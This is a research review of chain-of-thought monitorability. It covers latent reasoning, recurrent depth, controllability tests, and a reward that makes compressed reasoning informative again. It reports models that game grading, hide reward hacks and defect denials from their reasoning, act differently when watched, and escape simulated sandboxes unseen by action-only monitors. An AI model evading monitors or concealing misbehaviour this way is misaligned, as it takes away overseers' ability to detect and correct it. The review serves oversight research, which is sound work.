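Ferreira and colleagues compared versions of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. On school maths, accuracy was 61.9% with written steps, 55.5% with CODI, 56.1% with SIM-CoT and 25.5% with no reasoning. Internal states therefore preserved most of the benefit of written steps. Deng and colleagues found that written solutions in this dataset, reduced to bare equations, have a median of about 24 tokens, so using six states instead cuts the number of sequential passes before the answer by roughly three-quarters. On common-sense questions, the version with no reasoning scored highest, at 68.3%, and the version with written reasoning scored lowest, at 62.9%. The internal states may have contributed little on these questions, and earlier researchers found that removing them did not reduce accuracy.

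Published work on methods of this kind had stayed with small models. The largest model with released trained versions from both CODI and SIM-CoT had 1 billion parameters. In February 2026, *GTS* still described the use of extra computation in continuous states as relatively unexplored.

Latent reasoning then reached a frontier model, according to news reports. In September 2026, The Information reported that OpenAI had built its Astra model with a new architecture that could make its reasoning harder to monitor. TechCrunch called the technique "recurrent depth", according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026). Such a network runs some of its layers repeatedly, so it can do more computation before it writes each token. *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) reports that the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt said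 the news, if true, might be the worst development for AI safety so far. Recurrent depth reduces how much the model needs to write but, unlike CODI, does not require a developer to remove the chain of thought. Pachocki and colleagues confirm that some changes of architecture improve a model's ability to reason without text.

### Monitoring a model that doesn't write its steps

Ferreira and colleagues tested how much worse a monitor performs when the written steps disappear. They added a user's opinion to each question as a hint, such as "I think the answer is 1020 but I'm curious to hear what you think". They counted a model as relying on the hint only if it gave a different answer without it, and the monitor had to detect this reliance from the hinted response alone. The suggested answer was always correct. Wrong hints would have made the monitor's task trivial, since these models seldom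 reach the same wrong answer on their own.

The original models used the hints erratically, and correct hints actually lowered CODI's maths score to 30.7%. Ferreira and colleagues therefore trained every version to exploit hints, until all of them got at least 93% right when a hint was present. They then tried several kinds of monitor:

- Text monitors read the question and the response. One was an ordinary language model with instructions, and others had trained on labelled examples of hint use.
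- Verbalised states gave text monitors something to read when the model wrote no steps. SIM-CoT's decoder provided one translation. The logit lens provided another by listing the words that each internal state most resembles.
- A probe, which is a small classifier, read the network's internal numbers at the answer.

The table shows the trained monitors' average scores on the kinds of question they were trained on, calculated from the results Ferreira and colleagues give for unfamiliar questions. The score, AUROC, is the probability that the monitor gives a higher rating to a randomly chosen case of hint use than to a randomly chosen case without it, so guessing scores 0.5. For CODI and SIM-CoT, the text comes from the logit lens.

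| Model | Maths, text | Maths, probe | Common sense, text | Common sense, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written steps | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.68 | 0.81 |
| CODI | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.91 |
| SIM-CoT | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| No reasoning | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.71 | 0.94 |

In maths, monitors did about equally well whether or not the model wrote out its steps. On common-sense questions, written reasoning gave no advantage, and probes usually did better than text monitors. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that monitorability depended more on the task and on access to the model's internals than on whether the model wrote out its reasoning.

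The difference between tasks came from contradictions between the reasoning and the answer. In one maths trace, the model calculated 80 and then answered 60, the hinted number. Such mismatches appeared in 79% of the maths responses that relied on a hint and 4% of the rest. The gap was smaller for common-sense questions, at 26% and 7%, because a model can usually write a plausible case for any option. When the researchers forced a mismatch by swapping in reasoning from unrelated common-sense questions, the text monitor's score rose from 0.68 to 0.82.

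SIM-CoT's decoder, built to make the states interpretable, helped little. In maths its output was noisy and repetitive, and on common-sense questions it turned every state into an uninformative phrase beginning with "People". The logit lens worked better in maths, where it often recovered numbers from the calculation.

Some of these monitors may not have detected hint use itself. Because the hints were correct, relying on one meant that the model would otherwise have got the question wrong, so a monitor could score well by recognising hard questions. That might explain how a text monitor reached 0.87 in maths for the model with no reasoning, when it could read only the question and the answer. A probe might likewise be detecting the model's uncertainty.

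The experiment also concerns a kind of influence that written reasoning reveals poorly. Copying a hint takes one step, and Bürger and colleagues found that models can leave such influences out of their written reasoning even when they need text for the rest of the problem. The problems in this experiment took only two or three steps on average. A plan that takes hundreds of steps would leave far more in a written trace, and the experiment does not show that a probe could recover such a plan from internal states.

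Text also has a practical advantage. The ordinary language model, with no training on hint use, scored about 0.88 when it read written maths steps. Probes need access to the network's internals and labelled examples of the behaviour, which an overseer may not have for a new kind of misbehaviour. They can also fail on unfamiliar material. When the common-sense questions came from a different dataset, the probe's score fell from 0.91 to 0.74 for CODI and from 0.78 to 0.53, barely better than guessing, for SIM-CoT. Ferreira and colleagues leave open whether the internal signal would remain after reinforcement learning, since other researchers have shown that models can learn to evade probes.

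## What OpenAI and the UK AI Security Institute measured in frontier models

A length penalty penalizes a model for writing more text, but a model may also write less because it has become able to do more without text. Better pretraining or a new architecture can bring that ability even if nobody is trying to save tokens. Two of the four conditions for losing an ability are that using it is a burden and that a less burdensome substitute exists. A length penalty creates the burden, and being able to do more without text provides the substitute. The tests of frontier models by OpenAI and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) mostly measure how much models can do without text.

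### OpenAI's 13 evaluations

In December 2025 OpenAI published 13 evaluations, covering 24 environments, of how well a monitor can predict what a model does. They are of three types:

- **Intervention evaluations** change something in the model's surroundings, as the hint test does. The monitor has to find in the chain of thought why the behaviour changed.
- **Process evaluations** use tasks with few possible solutions, such as a maths problem that yields only to certain theorems. Experts list the possible routes, and the monitor has to identify the steps the model took.
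- **Outcome-property evaluations** concern something that researchers can check independently, such as whether a program cheats on its tests. The monitor has to predict it from the reasoning or the actions.

In almost every setting, monitors did much better with the chain of thought than with only the actions and answers. They also gained more from extra reasoning of their own when they could read the chain of thought. But monitorability was very low on Scruples, which tests whether a model's reasoning reveals that it is trying to please the user. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) later released most of the datasets in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, with a filter that stops hints with no real effect from distorting the scores.

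Models were easier to monitor when OpenAI raised their reasoning effort, which made them write more in general. Two other findings seem to conflict with this but come from different comparisons. Anthropic found that traces omitting a hint were longer on average, but it compared traces that a model happened to write at different lengths, and a trace may be long because the question was hard or the model was wavering. In the re-analysis, penalised models were more often faithful, but the comparison was between models before and after training with a penalty. A customer who chooses a low effort setting could therefore make a model harder to monitor, even if a length penalty in training would not have.

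OpenAI also tracked monitorability through two of its frontier reinforcement learning runs. It rose in the first steps and then changed little, much as it did in the small models that Xiong and colleagues trained. OpenAI notes that these are only two data points and that far more training might still cause a decline. Besides limits on length, it suggests two possible causes of such a decline. A model might learn to avoid lines of thought that tend to end in low-scoring answers, or random noise in the training updates might make its language drift. OpenAI did not compare runs with different limits on length, so this result concerns reinforcement learning in general, not efficiency pressure.

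### Paying for readable reasoning

A larger network does more computation for each token it writes, so more of its reasoning can happen outside the text. To test whether this makes large models harder to monitor, OpenAI trained a family of models spanning a hundredfold range of pretraining compute, then gave each the same reinforcement learning on maths, science and coding tasks. It ran every model at several levels of reasoning effort and compared the monitorability of models that were equally capable on graduate-level science questions, competition maths and programming problems.

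The smaller models were generally easier to monitor than larger ones of equal capability. As an invented example of the compute a developer would need, suppose a large model uses 10 units per token and a small one uses 2.

| Option | Tokens | Compute | Problems solved | Monitorability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large model, low effort | 1,000 | 10,000 | 70% | 0.50 |
| Large model, more effort | 2,000 | 20,000 | 74% | 0.55 |
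| Small model, high effort | 10,000 | 20,000 | 70% | 0.70 |

A developer who replaces the large model at low effort with the small model solves as many problems but uses twice the compute. The extra 10,000 units are one form of the monitorability tax. If the developer would have used 20,000 units anyway, the tax is a loss of capability instead. The small model solves 4 percentage points fewer problems than the large model at higher effort, but its monitorability is 0.70 rather than 0.55. In OpenAI's comparison, the loss of capability was small and the gain in monitorability was much larger.

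The small model in the example is also slower. It writes ten times as many tokens as the large model does at low effort, one after another, so even if each token took a quarter of the time, the user would wait two and a half times as long. OpenAI left waiting time out of its comparison, but acknowledges that such delays may affect some deployment decisions.

OpenAI trained each model only once, so some of the differences between sizes could be due to chance. The model it calls "medium" was well off the trend in monitorability, possibly for this reason. The capability tests also resembled the training tasks, so the trade-off could be different on unfamiliar tasks.

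This is OpenAI's most direct evidence on efficiency pressure, though the pressure comes from choosing which model to deploy and how much reasoning effort to use, not from a penalty in training. A large model at low effort is attractive because it can do more in each forward pass and so needs few tokens. In this case, it is hard to separate saving compute from reasoning less in text.

Follow-up questions may produce readable reasoning with less compute. After a model had answered, OpenAI asked it a question, such as whether it had made meaningful use of a hint, and gave the new chain of thought to the monitor. This improved monitorability, especially for responses written at low effort, and repeating the question helped further. The improvement was smaller when the monitor received only the model's reply to the follow-up, so the reasoning contained useful information that the reply left out.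 Questioning 5% of responses would increase total token use by 5% if each follow-up took as many tokens as the original response. OpenAI calls these results preliminary because it tried few kinds of question.

### Answers without working

By November 2026 OpenAI's researchers were more pessimistic. Pachocki and colleagues conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent. They studied how pretraining, architecture, reinforcement learning and model-generated data affect two proxies for monitorability. The first is no-CoT capability, or what a model can solve without writing any chain of thought. The second is CoT controllability, or how well a model can alter its chain of thought on request while still doing the task.

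Researchers often express no-CoT capability as a time horizon, which is the time a person would need to solve the hardest problems a model can reliably solve when made to answer immediately. Ward, Gould and Woodruff found in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that this horizon had doubled roughly every year.

Pachocki and colleagues found that models reason better without text when their base model (the network before any further training) has lower perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text:

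perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln p),

where N is the number of tokens and p is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. If a model gives two successive tokens probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8, its perplexity is 4, as if it had been choosing each time among four equally likely tokens. draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects further evidence that the two measures are strongly correlated, and asks all frontier developers to publish the relationship for their own models, as OpenAI has.

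One likely reason for the correlation is that people leave out steps when they write. A textbook may give 12 × 34 = 408 without the partial products, and a model can predict "408" with confidence only if it has memorised the product or can work it out internally. Pretraining would then reward a model for doing steps internally, even with no length penalty.

In AISI's tests, GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without written working. The earlier models tested could only solve problems that would take such a student at most about 6 minutes. These times are estimates of difficulty, reported in 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news article on the institute's December findings.

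Ward and colleagues had expected slower progress. Their median forecast, as summarised by the research training programme MATS, was that the horizon could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and 25 minutes by 2030, doubling about every 13 months. At that rate, going from 6 minutes to 40 would take about three years. The comparison is rough because the two groups may have used different problems and different estimates of human time.

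The jump may also be partly an artefact. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a long review of OpenAI's published safety tests, describes an earlier estimate by AISI of about 30 minutes. AISI warned then that it had little time for the work and that contamination might have inflated the figure, meaning that some of the test problems might have been in Astra's training data. Outside researchers can't easily check, because OpenAI does not let the public run Astra with its reasoning switched off.

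These capability findings change what a length penalty would do. Suppose models are trained with Arora and Zanette's reward, with α at 0.2, and some working adds one standard deviation to a response of average length. A weaker model might be right 80% of the time without the working and 90% with it. Including the working would raise its expected reward from 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 to 0.9 × 0.854 = 0.77, so training would favour keeping it. A stronger model might be right 88% of the time without the working and 90% with it. Including the working would lower its expected reward from 0.79 to 0.77, so training would favour leaving it out. The same penalty can therefore remove more of the text as models improve.

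### More computation for each token

Recurrent depth, or looping, which Astra reportedly uses, also lets a model do more computation before it writes each token. If a Transformer with 60 layers runs 20 of them four times each, a pass is 40 + 4 × 20 = 120 layers deep, but the network has no more parameters. The deeper pass takes about twice the compute, so looping reduces total compute if it cuts the number of tokens by more than half. A developer could therefore adopt it to spend less money on generating text, to make the model more capable, or both.

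The press reports about Astra led to a dispute about how much the technique matters. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, reports that safety researchers say the model reasons less in visible text. Constantin also notes that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, co-authored the 2025 position paper that asked developers to report such changes. According to *Astra is hard to monitor*, OpenAI says that Astra uses only a small amount of recurrent depth and that the effect on monitorability so far is minimal.

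*GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning* (Raschka, 2026) treated Astra's looped architecture as a rumour and questioned whether looping has anything to do with hiding a chain of thought. In December, draganover still described Astra as "reportedly" looped, but argued that looped designs can increase what a model does without text by more than lower perplexity alone would. Pachocki and colleagues found that some architectural changes improve reasoning without text. This makes the concern about looping reasonable in general, but does not show how much looping contributed to Astra's 40 minutes.

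### Control over the text

A model that writes out a lot of reasoning might still choose what to leave out. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* reported that models were very bad at controlling what their reasoning contains. It used more than 13,000 tasks, each combining a problem from an existing benchmark with an instruction about the reasoning, such as to use only lowercase letters, avoid certain keywords or end each sentence with a given word. Across the 13 models tested, the share of chains of thought that complied ranged from 0.1% to 15.4%. The models often wrote in their reasoning that they were breaking the instruction, then kept breaking it.

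Larger models had somewhat more control over their reasoning, though the gain shrank as size increased. Control fell when models reasoned for longer, and it fell more than tenfold during the reinforcement learning of one small open model, OLMo-3-7B-RL-Zero-Math. Telling models they were being observed raised their scores only slightly. OpenAI concluded that controllability was unlikely to be a major risk to monitoring at the time.

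A simple calculation shows why length matters so much. Suppose a model has to obey the instruction in every sentence, and manages it in each one with probability q, independently of the others. A trace of n sentences then complies with probability

qⁿ.

With q at 99%, the model complies in 82% of 20-sentence traces but only 13% of 200-sentence traces. A length penalty could therefore raise the score by shortening traces, even if the model became no better at following the instruction.

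That explanation can't account for Astra's results, because OpenAI compared it with its predecessors on traces of similar length. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes figures from OpenAI's system card (its report on the model's safety tests) showing that Astra complied in 60.9% of chains of thought of 750 to 1,250 tokens. Two earlier models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 Thinking, managed only 16.1% and 1.7%. If such a trace has about 50 sentences, the formula implies that Astra slips in about 1% of sentences, Sol in 3.6% and GPT-5.5 in 7.8%. Fairly small improvements per sentence can therefore raise the score a lot.

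With the same 1% slip rate, Astra would comply in fewer than 1% of traces of 500 sentences. Consistent with this, AISI found that recent models were better than earlier ones at leaving out specified content but could rarely keep it up when the reasoning ran to tens of thousands of words. Long reasoning therefore still gives some protection, and anything that shortens it, including a length penalty, weakens that protection. Astra also uses fewer tokens than its predecessors, so more of its reasoning is short enough for it to control.

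The effect of reinforcement learning on control is unclear. It reduced control in the March study, but Pachocki and colleagues found that both reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase it, and Astra's control rose during training. The findings may differ because the models practised different things. OLMo's run appears from its name to have covered only maths, while a frontier model also practises following detailed instructions, and that skill might carry over to its reasoning. Nobody has published a test of this explanation.

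Factors other than greater intelligence can also give a model more control over its chain of thought. In *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, Cheng (2026) posted results in which Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had more of this control than any current model. No one had noticed because the benchmark did not exist when Google released the model. Claude models also used to have much more control than OpenAI's. *Astra is hard to monitor* suggests that this may be because Anthropic had accidentally trained on the chain of thought.

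### What the two proxies miss

A model that can solve a problem without text may still write out its reasoning when it has the chance. No-CoT capability therefore shows how much reasoning a model could leave out, and how much a length penalty might remove, but not how much the model leaves out in practice. The controllability tests have a similar gap. Both OpenAI and AISI gave models explicit instructions, so their results don't show how often models leave things out in ordinary use. OpenAI's March study notes that the ideal test would use models that pursue misaligned goals of their own accord, to see whether they can shape their reasoning to avoid detection.

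*The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) tested whether more controllable models are harder to monitor. The researchers instructed 12 models to add something to their reasoning, change its style or suppress something in it, then compared the models' compliance with their scores on six of OpenAI's monitorability evaluations. The correlation varied with the kind of instruction and the evaluation. Some of this variation may be chance, because with only 12 models a rank correlation has to exceed about 0.59 to be statistically significant. Still, a single average controllability score is a poor guide to whether a particular kind of misbehaviour will show up in a model's reasoning.

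Training that grades the content of the reasoning can also reduce monitorability, an effect neither proxy is designed to capture. Google examined a small training run in which the reward could depend on the model's reasoning, and Cheng quotes the results from Google's safety card for Gemini 4 Argon. The model sometimes exploited flaws in the grading, which is known as reward hacking. The share of these hacks that the reasoning did not mention rose from 11.2% at the start of the run to 36.4% at the end. Signs of hacking became 26% more common in the solutions, while words related to hacking became 61% less common in the reasoning. In a comparable run where the reward could no longer depend on the reasoning, the model kept mentioning its hacks about as often as before.

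The comparison run makes this stronger evidence than most, although the run was small and not part of any released model. However, the evidence concerns pressure on what the text contains. A length penalty lowers the score equally for an admission and for any other sentence of the same length, whereas a grader that reads the reasoning can penalize the admission itself.

Brief or weak pressure of this kind may have little effect on monitorability. OpenAI disclosed that it had accidentally graded chains of thought while training several models, including GPT-5.4 mini. It found no clear drop in monitorability, though it could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. It still expects that enough of this pressure would reduce monitorability, and its policy is to avoid grading the reasoning.

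### When the monitor reads only actions

If models reveal less in their reasoning, overseers will depend more on watching their actions. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) therefore defines monitorability broadly, as how well we can tell what a system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. An earlier AISI report, published in May 2026 and based partly on interviews with 25 experts, covered how oversight might degrade. Taylor and colleagues followed it in December with results from the institute's pre-release tests of frontier models.

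In one of AISI's tests, models tried to escape a simulated sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a program can reach and do. The monitor checked only their actions, not their written reasoning. In the most weakly protected sandbox, 45% of the attempts that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without raising an alarm. The figure was below 15% for earlier models and 32% for the newest model tested, which AISI identifies only by the codename DERWENT.

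The 45% excludes the 64% of runs in which Mythos 5.2 refused to try, so the model escaped undetected in about 16% of all runs (0.36 × 45%). The version tested was a pre-release with its safeguards switched off. Comparing models only on the runs they attempted could mislead if they refused at different rates, or if Mythos 5.2 refused more often where escape was difficult. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complex actions, so it was weakest where a few simple steps were enough.

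By contrast, *Astra is hard to monitor* reports that in OpenAI's results, monitors that saw only the model's actions worked better for Astra than for its predecessors. The two results don't contradict each other, because the models and tasks were different. Neither result concerns efficiency pressure, but AISI's makes the loss of readable reasoning more serious, because the monitor may not have a reliable substitute for it.

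AISI also found that models sometimes behave differently when someone is monitoring them. It still considers monitoring useful but sees no sign that these trends will reverse on their own.

### Why Astra became harder to monitor

OpenAI's standard evaluations found that Astra's chain of thought contained less incriminating information about its misbehaviour than those of earlier models. *Astra is hard to monitor* attributes much of this to Astra's shorter reasoning, which gives the monitor less evidence. When Astra reasoned for long enough, its chain of thought could still provide enough evidence. On some tests, monitorability remained almost perfect or close to Sol's. On the review's reading, the decline is concentrated in tests where the reasoning could count against the model, such as those on destructive actions and health questions.

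The OpenAI researcher Tomek Korbak attributed the decline to a jump in intelligence, rather than to direct optimisation pressure on the chain of thought or changes in architecture. Ability did increase sharply. Raschka notes that Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of logic puzzles and generalisation, while Sol had scored 7.8%.

The review attributes much of the decline to capability but argues that this probably isn't the whole explanation. The drop was larger than past trends suggested, and apparently nobody had predicted one of this size. Recurrent depth must have contributed something, even if OpenAI thinks it was little. The training data may also have changed, since the internet now contains many accounts of AI companies reading their models' reasoning. These are reasons to look for another cause, but they don't identify one, and a trend based on a few earlier models is weak evidence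 of how large the drop should have been.

The role of efficiency pressure is also unknown. It is unclear whether "direct optimization pressure" in Korbak's statement includes a penalty on length. If OpenAI did penalise length, Astra's reasoning could be short because of the penalty, because Astra is better able to work without text, or both. Comparing Astra's and Sol's monitorability on traces of equal length, as OpenAI did for controllability, would show how much of the decline comes from brevity. To find out whether a penalty caused the brevity, OpenAI would have to train a similar model without one.

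OpenAI wrote in the system card that a few more declines like this one would probably make it much less confident that it could detect many kinds of misaligned behaviour. The company is looking into monitors that read a network's internal activity and whether it can reverse the rise in controllability. It is also working on ways to reward monitorability in training without teaching models to disguise their reasoning.

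## Rewarding compressed reasoning for being informative

If a length penalty removes reasoning because that reasoning earns no reward, rewarding it should bring some of it back. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues tested this in *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) on GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI. They first shortened the model's reasoning with a length penalty, which made it less monitorable. They then trained the model again, rewarding reasoning that helps predict the output. This recovered 24% to 56% of the lost monitorability, depending on the test questions, and the reasoning stayed much shorter than it was originally.

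### How much a reader learns

The reward is based on mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another:

information = H(output, given the prompt) − H(output, given the prompt and the reasoning).

H is entropy, the measure of unpredictability introduced earlier. Suppose a model cheats on half of its attempts at a coding task. Someone who has seen only the prompt has one bit of uncertainty about whether the next attempt will involve cheating. Half of the model's traces mention the visible tests, and the model cheats on 90% of the attempts with such traces and 10% of the others. Reading the trace cuts the uncertainty to 0.47 bits, so the trace provides 0.53 bits of information. If compression removes so many of these remarks that the rates become 70% and 30%, reading the trace leaves 0.88 bits of uncertainty and provides only 0.12 bits of information.

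The measure doesn't depend on what the words mean. A model would get the full bit if it described cheating before every honest attempt and an honest plan before every attempt where it cheated. The measure is zero if the model always cheats, because the reader then has nothing left to predict.

### A reward without labels or a monitor

The reward for an attempt compares how probable its output is after its own reasoning with how probable the same output is after the reasoning from all the model's attempts at that prompt:

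reward = [ln p(output | own reasoning) − ln(average p(output | each attempt's reasoning))] / output length.

For example, a model might make four attempts at a question with a one-token answer. If one attempt's answer has a probability of 80% after its own reasoning trace and 20% after each of the other three, the average across all four is 35% and the reward is ln(0.80/0.35), or about 0.83. If the answer has a probability of 80% after all four traces, the reward is zero, because the attempt's own trace made the answer no more likely than the others did.

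This formula uses only the model's own probabilities, so nobody has to label outputs as right, wrong or dishonest, and no monitor reads the reasoning. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in a summary of *Monitorability Is Trainable*, say that this avoids training against the monitor, since the reward doesn't reveal what any particular monitor looks for. It also suits overseers who don't know in advance what kind of misbehaviour they will need to detect.

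Anwar and colleagues added a cap on rewards within each group of attempts, so that the most informative quarter all earned the same. This focuses training on improving the least informative reasoning. They also limited how far training could change the outputs that follow a given piece of reasoning, because otherwise the model could raise its score by inventing a private code in which familiar words lead to new outputs.

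They measured that change by the chi-squared divergence, the average squared proportional change in the outputs' probabilities. Shifting a 50–50 choice to 75–25 gives a divergence of 0.25, and shifting it to 100–0 gives 1. They tried limits of 0.5 and 1 for the compressed model.

### Repairing a compressed model

To shorten the model's reasoning, Anwar and colleagues trained it for 200 steps on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, with eight attempts at each question. A correct answer earned one point. The length penalty applied only when all eight attempts were right, which limited it to questions the model found easy. Attempts up to the median length kept the full point, and beyond that the reward decreased linearly, reaching zero for the longest attempt. If the median was 800 tokens and the longest attempt 1,200, a 15-token disclosure would not change the reward for a short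 attempt but would lower it by about 0.04 points for a long one.

A judge model graded the reasoning for coverage and legibility on Emmons and colleagues' 0-to-4 scales. The monitorability score is the geometric mean of the two grades. The table gives median reasoning length, monitorability score, and accuracy. The repaired model has the looser limit of 1.

| Version | GPQA-Diamond | MMLU-Pro | AIME 2024–2025 |
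|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 881 tokens, 3.79, 50.4% | 258 tokens, 3.96, 78.6% | 2,646 tokens, 3.87, 77.9% |
| Compressed, 100 steps | 367 tokens, 3.62, 46.5% | 115 tokens, 3.91, 76.7% | 1,583 tokens, 3.73, 60.8% |
| Compressed, 200 steps | 261 tokens, 3.48, 44.3% | 89 tokens, 3.87, 75.5% | 1,255 tokens, 3.63, 58.8% |
| 200 steps, then repaired | 384 tokens, 3.66, 46.6% | 119 tokens, 3.91, 76.7% | 1,637 tokens, 3.69, 64.2% |

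Compression removed 70% of the text on GPQA-Diamond but lowered monitorability by only 8%. Most of that drop came from coverage, so the remaining text was still easy to follow but left out more steps. Accuracy on the AIME competition problems fell by 19 percentage points, so the model had also lost reasoning it needed.

On GPQA-Diamond, the repair recovered 56% of the lost monitorability, measured by the judge's average score over four traces per question, and kept 80% of the token savings. Measured by the lowest of the four scores, the recovery was 61%. The repair recovered 42% of the loss in average score on MMLU-Pro, a broad set of exam questions, and 24% on AIME. It probably did best on GPQA-Diamond because those questions come from the set used for training. Accuracy rose slightly on all three tests, although the reward did not depend on whether answers were correct.

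These are a judge's opinions of the text. Anwar and colleagues did not test whether a monitor could catch the compressed or repaired model misbehaving.

### Better text or just more of it

The repaired model writes more than the compressed one, and longer traces have more room for the reasoning steps a judge looks for. The model compressed for only 100 training steps is a useful comparison because its traces are about as long as the repaired model's. The repaired model scores slightly higher than that model on GPQA-Diamond, about the same on MMLU-Pro and slightly lower on AIME.

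A developer could therefore have got much the same result by stopping the compression after 100 of its 200 steps. Compared with the full run, this would have kept 83% of the token savings on GPQA-Diamond and avoided 44% of the loss in monitorability. On AIME, it would have kept 76% of the savings and avoided 44% of the loss, which is better than the repair on both measures.

Another of their tests suggests that the restored text was not padding. They cut traces at every eighth sentence, had the model finish its answer many times from each point, and looked for passages that changed the probability of the trace's own final answer by more than 10 percentage points. Such passages made up 29% of those tested in the original model, 26% in the compressed one, and 31% in the repaired one. The uncertainty ranges overlap, so this is only mild evidence.

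Under the same reward, the original, uncompressed model's traces grew from an average of 71 sentences to 115, and the share of influential passages fell slightly. A smaller model's traces on ethical dilemmas grew from 33 sentences to 61 after 50 training steps and 109 after 100. The reward does not limit the length of the reasoning, so a developer who wants to save tokens would have to add a length penalty. Anwar and colleagues leave open whether the gains would persist with such a penalty.

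The experiment still shows that the compressed model could write fuller reasoning, since it did so once the reward gave credit for being informative. The loss was therefore at least partly due to what the reward credited. Of the four conditions, Anwar and colleagues changed whether the benefit is credited. The preference method that shortened reasoning with less loss of safety may have worked for a similar reason, since it selected responses for quality as well as brevity. However, the repair also ended the length penalty, and the experiment lacks a control trained further with neither the penalty nor the new reward, which would show how much of the text returns without any credit for it.

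### Models that had learned to hide

Anwar and colleagues also repaired two models whose reasoning had become less informative for reasons other than length. One was a small Qwen model that had learned to cheat on coding tests while evading a monitor. The repair cut its cheating from 86% of attempts to 27% and raised the share of cheats that the monitor caught from 1% to 37%. The other had learned from synthetic documents to deny product defects to customers and to keep its intentions out of its reasoning. After the repair, it denied the defect in 25% of the cases that had one, down from 56%, and a monitor caught 93% of those denials, up from 40%.

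In both cases the model became more honest as well as easier to read. Anwar and colleagues distinguish between revelation, where a model behaves the same way but discloses it, and replacement, where it reasons differently and then behaves differently. Replacement explains most of the improvement in the coding model. The unrepaired model solved 48% of the tasks when given the repaired model's reasoning, compared with 12% when it used its own. Because behaviour also improved, these results are poor evidence on whether a model that keeps misbehaving will start to disclose it.

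### The earlier study

The reward comes from Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, who used it to prevent damage during training instead of repairing it afterwards. They added it to the ordinary reward for the task:

total reward = task reward + min(a × information, b),

where *a* sets how strongly the information counts and *b* caps its contribution. In the hardest setting, the model also earned a reward for convincing a monitor that it wasn't cheating.

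Each task had a flaw that the model could exploit. The coding task checked only two visible tests, the maths task accepted any negative number, and the third task, translating mathematical statements into the Lean proof language, rewarded any translation that compiled, even a meaningless one. The table gives the monitor's accuracy, then the share of attempts in which the model cheated.

| Reward | Coding | Maths | Lean |
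|---|---|---|---|
| Task only | 92%, 96% | 32%, 99% | 16%, 85% |
| Task and convincing the monitor | 28%, 72% | 6%, 97% | 1%, 98% |
| The same, with information | 89%, 12% | 94%, 1% | 51%, 26% |

In maths and Lean, the monitor did badly even when the reward depended only on the task. The models wrote reasoning that looked genuine and then gave an answer that exploited the flaw. Reasoning can therefore stop being a guide to behaviour even without a length penalty or pressure from a monitor.

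The accuracy figures in the last row overstate the benefit of the reward. When a model seldom cheats, a monitor that clears every attempt will usually be right. Such a monitor would have scored 88% in coding, 99% in maths and 74% in Lean, and the real monitor beat it only in coding, very slightly. The fall in cheating and the rise in judged coverage are more impressive. Compared with the row above, coverage rose from 1.7 to 2.6 in coding and from 1.0 to 2.5 in Lean.

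### Informative without giving the cause

Reasoning can carry a lot of information about an output but none about what an overseer wants to know. Suppose a model lays out its code in one of two styles and cheats half the time whichever style it uses. If the reasoning mentions only the style, it carries one bit of information about the output and none about cheating. In the earlier study, Anwar and colleagues prove that information about the output is necessary but not sufficient for reasoning to help a monitor. They respond to this problem by arguing that if training only adds information, no property of the output becomes harder to predict and at least one becomes easier. They acknowledge that real training may also remove information.

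That reply covers only properties of the output, whereas the hint test concerns what caused it. In the example of the patient with chest pain, suppose half of the attempts follow the metadata to C and half choose A. A trace ending "So C" and one ending "The metadata gives C, so C" both make the answer C nearly certain, so both earn about ln 2, or 0.69. If every attempt follows the metadata, both earn nothing, because the prompt already makes the answer predictable. Unlike a length penalty, the reward doesn't penalise a trace for mentioning the metadata, but it gives no credit for doing so either.

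The closest experiment used the ethical dilemmas, with a cue in the prompt that favoured one answer. After training, the share of traces with at least one influential passage rose from 24% to 32%, while the model chose the favoured answer about as often as before. This suggests more traces affected the answer, though the increase could be close to zero. A hint test on the compressed and repaired models would show whether the traces mention the cue, which this experiment doesn't.

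### What a reward on reasoning can distort

Rewarding a model for informative reasoning means grading its reasoning, which OpenAI avoids doing. The forum post *What is the right way to do a ban on neuralese* explains why such grading worries people. Developers' risk reports assume that models can't carry out sophisticated sabotage without being caught, and that assumption depends partly on models being bad at controlling what they write in their reasoning. Training on the reasoning might teach them to control it.

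Leaving the reasoning out of the reward does not fully protect it. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* shows that a model trained only to produce safe-looking outputs may start to write safe-looking reasoning too. The habit can carry over from outputs to reasoning, and training also reinforces safe-looking reasoning because it makes safe-looking outputs more likely. Rewarding reasoning does not always do visible harm, however. OpenAI found no clear drop in monitorability after accidentally grading reasoning during training, and Redwood Research mostly agrees with that analysis in *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*.

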